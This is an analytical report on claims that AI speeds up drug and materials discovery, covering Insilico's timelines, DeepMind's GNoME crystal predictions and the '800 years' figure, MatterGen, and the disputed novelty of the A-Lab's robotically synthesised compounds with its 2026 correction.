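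If baricitinib, an existing pill for which AI suggested a new use, counts as an AI-discovered treatment, the FDA first approved one in 2022. A loose definition could also include nirmatrelvir, because Pfizer says computational and structure-based design helped identify it. Such a definition would therefore include some very fast programmes whose speed came from the COVID-19 pandemic.

Buyers of finished drugs apparently pay little attention to the AI label. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, said "they don't care whether it was made using AI or by people", according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). They look at how well the drug works, how safe it is and how it differs from others. The method matters more to them, he said, when they hire an AI company before a project begins. The commercial incentive to overuse the label therefore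 arises mainly when companies are selling their software or services, which is also when they quote timelines.

### Insilico's speedup, recalculated

The table divides several baselines by Insilico's own times. The times to a candidate are the 13-month average and rentosertib's 18 months, and the time to the first human dose is rentosertib's 30 months.

| Stretch | Baseline | Baseline, months | Insilico, months | Speedup |
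|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | Eli Lilly model | 54 | 13–18 | 3.0–4.2 |
| Target to candidate | Industry average quoted by Insilico | 30–48 | 13–18 | 1.7–3.7 |
| Target to candidate | Chinese companies, on Zhavoronkov's estimate | 30 | 13–18 | 1.7–2.3 |
| Target to first human dose | Eli Lilly model | 66 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Target to first human dose | McKinsey's model outside China | 54 | 30 | 1.8 |
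| Target to first human dose | McKinsey's model in China | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Target to first human dose | Nirmatrelvir | 12 | 30 | 0.4 |

Excluding the pandemic, the speedup to a first human dose is between 1.2 and 2.2. The low end probably understates Insilico's speedup, because the Chinese company McKinsey describes is a very good one that copies a proven idea, and because it makes an antibody, which is a different kind of work. The high end doesn't account for any changes in the industry since 2007. A speedup of about 1.5 seems most likely, but the evidence isn't precise enough to support the second digit.

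The choice of baseline also affects the estimated speedup for the whole path to approval. Assuming Insilico's schedule for approval, rentosertib's fast early work makes the whole path 1.27 times as fast if reaching a candidate would otherwise take 54 months, as in the Lilly model. If it would take 30 months, as at a Chinese company, the early work saved only 12 months and the whole path is 1.09 times as fast.

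Insilico has published more about its timelines than most of its competitors, and Fierce Biotech quotes the company's hope that sharing such benchmarks "can drive efficiency across the industry". To establish a baseline, outsiders would also need the dates of comparable programmes that did not use AI. Ren Feng concedes that AI-developed drugs have not yet had a higher clinical success rate.

### A comparison that could settle it

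The cleanest test of how much time AI saves would take place inside one large drug company, or in several laboratories with the same funder. The organisers would pair targets that match on the type of protein, the existence of an X-ray structure and the number of known inhibitors. A coin toss would assign one target in each pair to a team using AI design tools and the other to a team using conventional methods. Both teams would have the same budget, contract laboratories and written standard for a candidate. The organisers would measure the time from the day of the coin toss to the first human dose. The analysis would include every programme, even abandoned ones, and would treat those still running as unfinished instead of dropping them.

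The number of programmes depends on the speedup one hopes to detect. If *S* is the true speedup and *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the durations, each group needs about

*n* = 16*σ*²/(ln *S*)²

finished programmes for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With *σ* = 0.5, about two-thirds of programmes take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median, which is a guess but not an extreme one. A twofold speedup would then need about 8 programmes a side, a 1.5-fold speedup about 25, and a 1.2-fold speedup about 120. Good pairing would lower these numbers. Failures would raise them, since about half of programmes in the Lilly model never reach a candidate.

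Detecting a 1.5-fold speedup in reaching a drug candidate would take about 100 programme starts. Insilico's 22 programmes would be nearly enough for one side of the comparison, and Fierce Biotech reports that 18 months of work on rentosertib cost the company about $2 million. Even if a conventional programme cost several times as much, a large drug company could pay for the experiment. Finding a control group is harder, because conventional chemists now use AI tools too, and a team told to avoid them might work less well than it did before the tools existed.

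An easier method is to reconstruct timelines from patents, papers and public announcements, which at least avoids relying on the companies for dates. By early 2022, such records showed that several AI-assisted programmes had finished both discovery and the safety studies in under four years, compared with five to six years historically. That is a speedup of at least 1.25 to 1.5 times, in line with the lower half of the range for rentosertib. But this method still selects programmes that succeeded, and compares them with the whole industry instead of with similar projects.

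Claims that AI saves time on trial paperwork have the same weaknesses, although writing is far easier to time than chemistry. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, which reviews such claims, every reported saving comes from a company that uses or sells the tool, and no independent group has replicated any of them. In the most explicit test, by Takeda and the software firm Weave Bio, AI cut the time needed to write an application to start human trials from about 100 hours to 3.7. The test had a sample of two and compared AI with a historical estimate, not with people doing the same work by hand at the same time. A hundred hours is two and a half working weeks for one person, so even eliminating all of it would barely shorten a stage that takes a year.

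## Databases of predicted crystals and the claim of 800 years of knowledge

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) does not explain how the 800 years were calculated, but other numbers in the post give almost exactly that figure. It appears to be the time that earlier computer searches would have needed to produce an equally long list. The list covers only the start of the first of seven stages from discovering a material to using it, because a crystal can be listed before anyone has made or measured it.

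### How a computer predicts that a crystal is stable

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in all directions. Researchers can calculate the energy of any such pattern with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method. A compound is stable only if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds. To check this, researchers compare its energy with that of every mixture of known compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. The lowest energies available across all proportions form a boundary called the convex hull. According to the calculation, a compound on the hull will not decompose. A compound above the hull could release energy by decomposing, and its distance from the hull is the amount of energy released, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

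The table gives an invented example with two elements, A and B. Energies are relative to the pure elements, which count as zero.

| Compound | Energy, meV per atom | Best competing mixture | Energy of the mixture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB (known) | −400 | A and AB₂ | −210 | on the hull |
| AB₂ (known) | −280 | AB and B | −267 | on the hull |
| A₃B (candidate) | −150 | A and AB | −200 | 50 above the hull |
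| AB₃ (candidate) | −250 | AB₂ and B | −210 | 40 below the old hull |

Four atoms of A₃B could regroup into two atoms of AB and two of pure A. That mixture has an average energy of −200 meV per atom, so A₃B is 50 meV per atom above the hull. AB₃ has a lower energy than the mixtures it competes with, so it becomes a new point on the hull, which changes the result for AB₂. A mixture of AB and AB₃ with the same composition as AB₂ has an energy of −300 meV per atom, so AB₂ is now 20 meV per atom above the hull, although its own energy has not changed.

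Distance from the hull is a useful but imperfect guide to what chemists can make. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, cite a study of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of crystals that people have made and measured. About half of its compounds lie on the hull, and 90% of the others lie within 67 meV per atom of it. Diamond is above the hull because graphite has a lower energy, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. A compound on the hull may be impossible to make in practice because the ingredients react to form something else first.

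### How GNoME searched

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) started from the 2021 versions of public databases of computed crystals, mainly the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD). GNoME generated new candidate crystals from them in two ways.

One way GNoME generated candidate crystals was to swap elements in known ones. Earlier programs usually replaced every atom of an element, while GNoME could also replace only some of them, which allows more complicated compounds. Swapping produced more than a billion candidates, and partial replacement contributed to 232,477 of the final 381,000 crystals. The other way began with a chemical formula and no structure. If GNoME predicted that a formula would come within 50 meV per atom of stability, the team tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

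Graph neural networks then estimated each candidate's energy. Each network represents atoms as points, links every atom to its neighbours within a set distance, and passes information along the links before calculating the total energy. Merchant and colleagues used ten networks and treated disagreement among their estimates as a sign of uncertainty. They ran DFT calculations only on the most promising candidates, added the results to the training data, and fed the stable crystals back into the pool of structures to modify. They repeated this cycle six times.

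The networks' typical error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. The share of GNoME's picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% when it worked from known structures, and from under 3% to 33% when it worked from formulas. At 6%, a team needs about 17 DFT calculations to find each stable crystal, and at 80% it needs 1.25. For known structures, GNoME cut the calculations needed per stable crystal at least 13-fold, a measured speedup of the computing stage. Much of the rest of the list's length comes from the enormous number of calculations Google ran.

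### What the search produced

All 2.2 million structures lie below the hull as it stood before GNoME, but many of them compete with one another, like AB₂ and AB₃ in the example, and only 381,000 lie on the new hull. Adding the earlier crystals that are still on the hull brings the number of stable crystals to 421,000, up from 48,000. GNoME's structures displaced at least 5,000 older entries from the hull, and later searches could displace GNoME's entries in the same way.

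Merchant and colleagues rechecked some of the compounds with a more accurate version of DFT. About 84% of those with two or three elements remained stable, as did 87% of those with four, compared with 90% of the Materials Project's own compounds. By this test, the more accurate calculation alone would rule out roughly one in seven of the crystals GNoME listed as stable.

The strongest evidence that the method finds real compounds comes from other laboratories, which kept making crystals after the 2021 data that GNoME started from. Of the structures in the ICSD, 736 matched GNoME's predictions. The matches are a fair test because GNoME did not use these results. However, they are only 0.2% of the list, and nobody recorded how often chemists tried to make a GNoME compound and failed, so the matches cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

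GNoME's list is no longer the longest. The ICSD had 299,045 entries in April 2024, according to the news site The Stack. That August, Google DeepMind widened its release to include crystals within 1 meV per atom of the hull. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) combines 55 collections into one.

| Collection | What it holds | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
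| ICSD | crystals determined by experiment | 299,045 | April 2024 |
| Materials Project | computed data on known and hypothetical crystals | over 200,000 | December 2025 |
| GNoME, first release | predicted crystals on the hull | 381,000 | November 2023 |
| GNoME, wider release | predicted crystals on or very near the hull | over 520,000 | August 2024 |
| Combined database | crystals from 55 sources | 14.6 million | October 2026 |

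The rows are not directly comparable, because some collections hold only stable crystals and others include unstable ones or several measurements of the same compound. A list is also easy to extend by allowing more elements per crystal, since 80 elements can form 3,160 pairs but about 1.6 million sets of four. In GNoME's released set, 87% of the crystals contain four or five elements, compared with 29% in the combined database.

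### Where the 800 years come from

Just before the 800-year claim, Merchant and Cubuk write that computational approaches had helped discover 28,000 new materials over the last decade, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, 2.2 million crystals would take 786 years, which fits both of their phrases, "nearly 800" and "about 800". They have not confirmed this calculation, but no other pair of numbers in the post gives a similar result.

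If this is the method, it compares two different kinds of count. The 28,000 is the growth in the number of crystals on the hull, from 20,000 known through experiments to 48,000. The 2.2 million includes structures that GNoME's later finds pushed off the hull. Counting only the structures still on the hull gives 381,000, or 136 years by the same method.

The earlier rate of discovery was also rising. Merchant and colleagues report that other groups increased the number of known stable crystals from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023, or about 6,000 a year.

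| What is counted | Number | Years at 2,800 a year | Years at 6,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures below the old hull | 2.2 million | 786 | 367 |
| Crystals on the new hull | 381,000 | 136 | 64 |

Even 64 years of earlier searching is a large gain, but both sides of the comparison consist mostly of computed crystals. The post says that each new stable crystal can take months of painstaking experiments, which encourages readers to think of the 800 years as laboratory work, though the baseline includes none.

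In drug-development terms, GNoME increased the number of candidates without changing the time needed to develop each one. The next stage, synthesis, cannot handle that many. According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 43 compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need more than 400 years to make 381,000 compounds.

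### Atoms that would probably mix

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) assessed whether the proposed compounds were credible, new and useful. They examined the first 250 of about 2,000 entries that the Materials Project displayed in detail, plus ten picked at random from the full list of 384,870, and found few that met all three conditions.

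Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection is that GNoME's crystals have every atom in a fixed place, while in real crystals, atoms of similar size and charge often occupy the same set of positions at random. Chemists call this disorder. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium in separate positions although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same radius. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the two to mix, which would make the compound a variant of a known type, La₂SeO₂.

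DFT misses this because it describes crystals at absolute zero, where disorder brings no advantage. At higher temperatures, random mixing lowers a crystal's free energy, which determines its stable form. If two elements share positions equally, mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature in kelvins. At 1,000 K, this is about 60 meV. In TbSmSeO₂, two of every five atoms are affected, so the reduction is about 24 meV per atom. An ordered arrangement would be stable only if it lowered the energy by more than that, which is unlikely for elements so alike.

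The problem affects far more than a few entries. Keeping similar atoms apart makes a crystal less symmetrical, so a database with many artificially ordered structures should contain unusually many low-symmetry crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri found this in GNoME, where the two symmetry types most common in the ICSD account for only 2.3% of structures, compared with about 16% in the ICSD.

*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) gives similar evidence. Its machine-learning model classified 55,619 of GNoME's four-element crystals as makeable. In 39,067 of them, or 70%, at least three of the elements are metals and at least two of those have atoms of similar size, so disorder is possible. The model cannot predict whether disorder would occur.

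About 42,000 GNoME entries contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium. A tonne of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Without these entries, the 136 years would fall to about 121. Other entries break basic chemical rules. Robert Palgrave of University College London told 404 Media that most high school students could see that H₂O₁₁, another GNoME prediction, does not look right.

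Cheetham and Seshadri matched all ten of their random entries to known structure types, but with such a small sample, the true share could be as low as 70%. They also credited GNoME with finding a new composition in a complicated family of alloys, and wrote that its generally credible compositions gave them confidence in the underlying approach.

Google DeepMind replied to 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It pointed to the hundreds of predicted compounds that other scientists had made, and said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. This reply answers the criticism that the structures are familiar, but not the criticism that many of the compounds would be disordered.

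Much of the disagreement depends on what "new" means. When Merchant and colleagues swapped elements, they kept only formulas absent from the Materials Project and the OQMD. By that standard GNoME's crystals are very new. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals with compounds added to the ICSD since 1980. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements found there, but 77% used a familiar ratio of atoms. How Google chose the sample is not fully documented, so the rest of the crystals may be less unusual.

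Putting new elements into a known structure can produce useful materials. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age* that changing a known material's composition step by step lowers the risk of failure and has improved the performance of real materials. They also say that a computed prediction is a candidate for the laboratory and becomes a discovery only when someone makes the material.

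### Duplicates and the calls for retraction

A further dispute concerns duplicate crystals. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, 2025, Chemical & Engineering News) reports that critics have called for the GNoME paper to be retracted. The mathematician Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues at the University of Liverpool found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's list, 43 triplets and one set of four. They estimated that more than 10% of the stable crystals were near duplicates of existing ones, often with an atom or two replaced.

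The exact duplicates involve fewer than 2,600 entries, under 1% of the list, and removing the extra copies would shorten the 136 years by less than six months. They matter more as a sign of poor checking. Kurlin's coauthor Daniel Widdowson finds exact copies hard to justify, because replacing an element should shift the surrounding atoms slightly when the computer recalculates the structure.

The share of near duplicates depends on the rule for deciding that two crystals are the same. Kurlin's method compares the positions of the atoms and ignores which elements they are, so a known structure with a substituted element can count as a copy. *Probing the limits of materials design* used a different structural fingerprint and matched only 3.3% of GNoME's crystals to anything in its 55 sources. That low figure does not rebut Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism, because an artificially ordered crystal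 can look new when compared with its disordered original.

Experimental databases also contain near duplicates. The organisation behind the Cambridge Structural Database defended keeping them in *Duplicate Dilemma* (Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, February 2026), explaining that laboratories often remeasure a compound under new conditions or with better instruments, and that a record of published work should keep every result. These reasons do not apply to a list of predictions.

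The dispute has so far led to a correction of a different paper. In April 2026, Kurlin reported in *Duplicate dilemma* that *Nature* had corrected the A-Lab paper and removed almost every use of "novel" and "discovery". He mentioned no correction or retraction of the GNoME paper. In July, the abstract of a talk, *Data Science exposed thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* (2026), still included GNoME among his field's examples.

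### MatterGen and its synthesised compound

GNoME proposes crystals and checks which are stable, and users then search the list for a useful one. Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative model, starts from the property a user wants and proposes crystals likely to have it.

Microsoft's blog post *MatterGen* compares generating crystals with searching a list of known candidates. The goal was to find crystals that are extremely hard to compress, with a bulk modulus above 400 gigapascals. The search levelled off at about 40 suitable crystals because the list ran out. MatterGen found more than 100 with 175 DFT calculations and was still finding more. However, the comparison depends on the length of the list, which has grown since. It also counts computed crystals, so like GNoME's hit rate it measures a gain in the first part of discovery.

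The preprint describing the model, *MatterGen* (2023), lists four new stable structures made of strontium, vanadium and oxygen. One has the formula SrVO₃, which the preprint describes as a well-known perovskite, a common type of crystal, so any novelty must be in how the atoms are arranged.

Chemists made one of MatterGen's proposals, TaCr₂O₆, to show that the method worked in the laboratory. The compound's measured resistance to compression was within 20% of the prediction, but its tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed instead of taking the separate positions the model had given them. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports that chemists had already made a disordered form in 1971. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes a reanalysis that placed the compound in a known family of disordered crystals. Microsoft's team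 had tried to avoid mistaking known crystals for new ones by matching ordered crystals to disordered ones, but the check missed TaCr₂O₆. The experiment gives some support to MatterGen's property prediction, but it did not produce a new compound.

### Attempts to make predicted compounds

Since 2025, researchers have tested predictions in the laboratory more systematically. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein and colleagues (2025) used software to pick database compounds that looked possible to make. Of the 16 samples they analysed, seven contained the target compound, two contained another arrangement of the same atoms, and seven contained neither.

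Few of these successes were new. Prein and colleagues found that three of the nine were almost identical to known structures. They counted another three as absent from the ICSD, but in one of these, Y₂MnFeO₆, the target made up only 3.3% of the sample and the rest was two known forms. *Experimental Evaluation*, however, reports that Prein and colleagues found six of the seven targets to be known compounds. The counts may differ because of the reference used, since a compound missing from the ICSD can still appear in the wider literature.

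*Experimental Evaluation* tested 34 compounds from the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria databases, all predicted to lie on the hull or very close to it. The experimenters chose compounds suited to arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the ingredients together, because it is cheap and much faster than repeated grinding and firing. Three of the 34 formed a previously unreported ordered crystal that was on the hull: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, all of which contain platinum.

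Three in 34 is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24%. The result does not transfer directly to GNoME, whose compounds come from a different source and usually contain more elements. Another method might have made some of the compounds that arc melting did not. But DFT rated these candidates as stable and they were convenient to make, so the low yield of new compounds is a reason for caution about treating a place on the hull as evidence that a compound can be made.

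Better predictions could raise the yield. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained models on the ICSD to predict whether a compound will be disordered. This would let researchers drop doubtful candidates before they reach the laboratory. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) warns that discovery rates will stay inflated unless databases also include disordered crystals for comparison.

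Models that predict directly whether a compound can be made are less reliable. Schlesinger and colleagues tested four of them on 2,673 hypothetical compounds. The researchers judged 16% of the compounds plausible, meaning that the compound lay within 100 meV per atom of the hull and had a recipe that favoured it over unwanted by-products. Three of the models predicted that 50% to 77% could be made. The same three classified as makeable 39% to 66% of the 679 compounds more than 200 meV per atom above the hull, which the researchers consider almost hopeless. The fourth, SynthNN, classified 14% of all the compounds as makeable, and far fewer of the unstable ones than the other three did. The study compared the models with theory rather than experiments because chemists seldom publish failed attempts.

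Recipes matter because two compounds about equally far from the hull can differ greatly in how easily they form. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are 31 and 33 meV per atom above it. But the ingredients of LaNb₃O₉ tend much more strongly to form another compound, LaNbO₄, so chemists have to work against that reaction.

According to Schlesinger and colleagues, estimating a material's stability and recipe takes hours with DFT and minutes with newer learned models, while an experiment takes days. Suppose a calculation takes two hours, an experiment takes three days, and one experiment in 11 yields a new compound, as in the arc-melting test. A laboratory testing its candidates one at a time would then spend 22 hours on computing and 33 days on experiments for each new compound. Instantaneous computing would shorten the total time by less than 3%.

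## The A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

Experiments take up nearly all the time needed to confirm a predicted compound, so Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder led a project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California to build the A-Lab, where robots do the experiments. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. The paper appeared in *Nature* on the day Google DeepMind announced GNoME.

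Other chemists soon argued that the software had misidentified most of the powders and that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026 *Nature* published a correction that lowered the count to 36 and explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software.

### Choosing targets and recipes

The group picked its targets from the Materials Project, the public database of computed crystals. Candidates had to lie on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, and to be missing from the ICSD, the catalogue of measured crystals. The group dropped compounds of only one or two elements, those with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from published papers. This left 432 candidates. Because the robots work in open air, the group kept only the 146 that calculations suggested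 would not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water vapour. The final targets were compounds from this shorter list whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

Chemists usually make such compounds by mixing powders, called precursors, and heating them until they react. The wrong precursors can form a stable by-product and react no further. A machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes for each of the A-Lab's targets.

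Szymanski and colleagues work through one case, MgNi(PO₃)₄, in their supplementary information. The first recipe combined the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. For the second, the model ranked published compounds by similarity to the target, took the recipe for BaMg₂(PO₄)₂ and replaced its barium ingredient with nickel oxide. Another model estimated a temperature for each of the five recipes, and the software used the average, 900 °C, for all of them so that they could share a furnace.

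### Mixing and heating

*Nature* has since retitled the corrected article *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Its methods section describes the robots. A dispenser weighs out the powders, and a mixer blends them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes. A robot arm then carries the dried mixtures to one of four furnaces, each of which holds eight samples. The furnace heats slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the final temperature, and stays there for four hours. For a recipe at 1,000 °C, heating and holding take about seven hours in total. After the sample cools, a shaker grinds it to a fine powder, and an instrument scans it with X-rays for eight minutes.

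People load the ingredients, clean sample holders and deal with faults. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, the average fault rate was about 3.9%. Most faults were mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick something up.

### Identifying a powder with X-rays

X-ray diffraction (XRD) depends on the regular spacing of atoms in a crystal. X-rays reflected from successive layers of atoms reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law,

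*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* the distance after which the layers repeat, and *θ* the angle between the beam and the layers. A scan records peaks at various values of 2*θ*. Their positions depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. If a powder contains several compounds, their peaks overlap in one pattern.

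To find out what a powder contains, chemists guess a set of compounds, calculate the pattern these would give, and adjust spacings and proportions until it fits the measured pattern, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab automated both the guess and the fit. A neural network made the guess, having learned from simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the target's elements. A second program did the refinement. It had learned by trial and error on eight measured patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, with a reward for reducing a single number that summarises the misfit.

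If the target made up more than half of the powder, the software stopped working on it.

### Learning from failed recipes

When the first recipes failed, a planning program called ARROWS³ designed new ones. It assumes that solids react two at a time, so it records which pairs of substances react and what they form. It recorded 88 such reactions during the 17 days. The program skipped any new recipe that would lead only to by-products that had already failed to produce the target. This removed up to 80% of the possible experiments for a target.

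CaFe₂P₂O₉ is an example. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, produced mostly glass. At 800 °C, all four gave the same two phosphates, Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄. Turning these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The program therefore tried combinations of ingredients that were not yet known to form FePO₄. One formed a different intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts with calcium oxide to form the target. At 1,000 °C, this recipe gave a powder that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

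### The result announced in 2023

The A-Lab tested 355 recipes, and 37% of them produced their target. Recipes that the first model adapted from published ones were enough for 35 of the 41 successes, and the other six depended on ARROWS³.

Szymanski and colleagues gave a reason for each of the 17 failures:

- Eleven targets formed too slowly, because the last step released little energy.
- One lost its phosphorus, which evaporated before it could react.
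- One melted and cooled to a glass.
- For three, the computed energies were probably wrong. One of these, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, always came out as LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV per atom above the hull.
- One, Ta₄PbO₁₁, was not on the hull to begin with, and its more stable competitors formed instead.

The researchers retried the eleven slow targets by hand. They heated six to higher temperatures, and they reground and reheated the other five. This produced two more compounds, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄, for a total of 43. Counting these two and leaving out the three targets with doubtful energies raised the success rate from 71% to 78%.

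The article stated that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets before.

### Four shortfalls

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, who also criticised GNoME's predictions, wrote on X that the article had "very serious problems", according to Chemistry World (2024). Leslie Schoop of Princeton University proposed that they examine all the data together. The resulting critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers the 43 claimed compounds. In seven samples, the target made up less than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error in the other 36, and a compound could have several.

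| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none of them.

The bad fits often left large peaks unexplained. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds, so they didn't need to assume that the target had formed. More generally, they object that the A-Lab's software checked whether the target could explain the pattern, but not whether known compounds explained it as well or better.

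A single misfit number is a poor guide to whether a proposed structure is correct. A small missing peak hardly changes the number but can disprove the structure, while an impurity peak of the same size may not matter. The A-Lab's refinement program was trained only to reduce this number.

### Ordered and disordered Mg₃NiO₄

The most common error, which affected two-thirds of the 36 compounds, came from neglecting disorder, which Cheetham and Seshadri also criticised in GNoME. Leeman and colleagues use Mg₃NiO₄ as an example, one of the two compounds that the A-Lab researchers had finished by hand.

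Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of rock salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating in all three directions. In the predicted Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites. Layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that contain only magnesium, so the arrangement repeats every 4.20 ångströms (Å; one Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). At the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 Å, Bragg's law gives a peak at 2*θ* = 21.1°. If the metals mix at random, every layer has the same average composition, so the reflections from neighbouring layers cancel completely at 21.1° and the first peak comes at about 37°.

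The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°. The structure file Szymanski and colleagues supplied with their article also describes the mixed version, not the predicted one.

In mixtures of the two oxides, the repeat distance falls almost in proportion to the share of nickel, from 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The sample's distance was 4.203 Å, which implies that 26% of its metal atoms are nickel, close to the 25% in the formula. The powder therefore had the intended composition but not the predicted structure. Researchers have studied such mixtures for decades, and the corrected supplement cites a 1992 paper that includes this composition.

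The extra peak is easy to see in Mg₃NiO₄ because its height grows with the square of the difference in electron count between the two metals. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, a difference of 16. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51, so the same arrangement of those two would give a peak roughly 250 times weaker, too weak for a routine scan to detect.

That problem affects several of the claimed compounds. Five of them contain lead, antimony and a third metal, in a structure type called pyrochlore. Chemists reported disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. For the one containing tin, the calculated diffraction patterns of the ordered and disordered versions are almost identical. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would produce a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans start at 10°.

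### How far the critique goes

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made three of its targets: CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Leeman and colleagues put the success rate at 3 in 58, or 5%, and count no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw data for their critique, so they reconstructed the patterns from the published plots, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. Where XRD can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, a good fit to the disordered version doesn't prove that the ordered one is absent. They argue that the known disordered compound is then the better explanation, and that anyone who claims a new one has to supply the evidence. They also expect that some of the ordered crystals could be made by other routes.

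CaFe₂P₂O₉ comes closest to a discovery. The earlier report describes it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, and Szymanski and colleagues say that report came out after they had submitted their article. If so, the A-Lab may have been the first laboratory to report making the compound on purpose, using a recipe that ARROWS³ had found.

### Ceder's replies

In December 2023 Ceder answered Palgrave on LinkedIn with additional data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the reported compounds. According to Chemistry World, he had "no doubt" that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His group later said the A-Lab offered a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, after which human chemists could improve the synthesis and study the material.

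Leeman and colleagues reject this as well. If at least 40 of the 43 patterns can be interpreted as showing that the target did not form, the experiments have not proved that those targets can be made. The objection is strongest for the bad fits. For disordered compounds, it depends on what counts as the target, because a powder like the Mg₃NiO₄ sample does show that the composition forms a single crystal type.

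Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, called the approach "worthy of high-level publication". She thinks it currently suits molecules better than inorganic solids. Changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure completely, while an inorganic solid can have some of its atoms replaced and still give nearly the same diffraction pattern. In her view, a knowledgeable person has to interpret the data until the software can handle such substitutions.

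### The correction of January 2026

*Nature* published the *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the article. In it, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

They also refined the patterns again by hand, and reviewers for the journal checked the work. The new analysis supported the software's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes. For the other four, known compounds could explain the peaks as well as the target could, so XRD alone could not distinguish between them. The group removed another compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the A-Lab's training data had included it by mistake.

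The article no longer describes 52 targets as unreported. It now says that many of the targets, or closely related compositions, had been reported before, and the supplement lists those reports. The group found no earlier report of a few targets, including CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆ and KBaPrWO₆. These are the most likely to be new, but the evidence that they formed is weak. Leeman and colleagues consider the fits for the two tungsten compounds meaningless, and the pattern expected for CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost the same as that of a known nickel phosphate.

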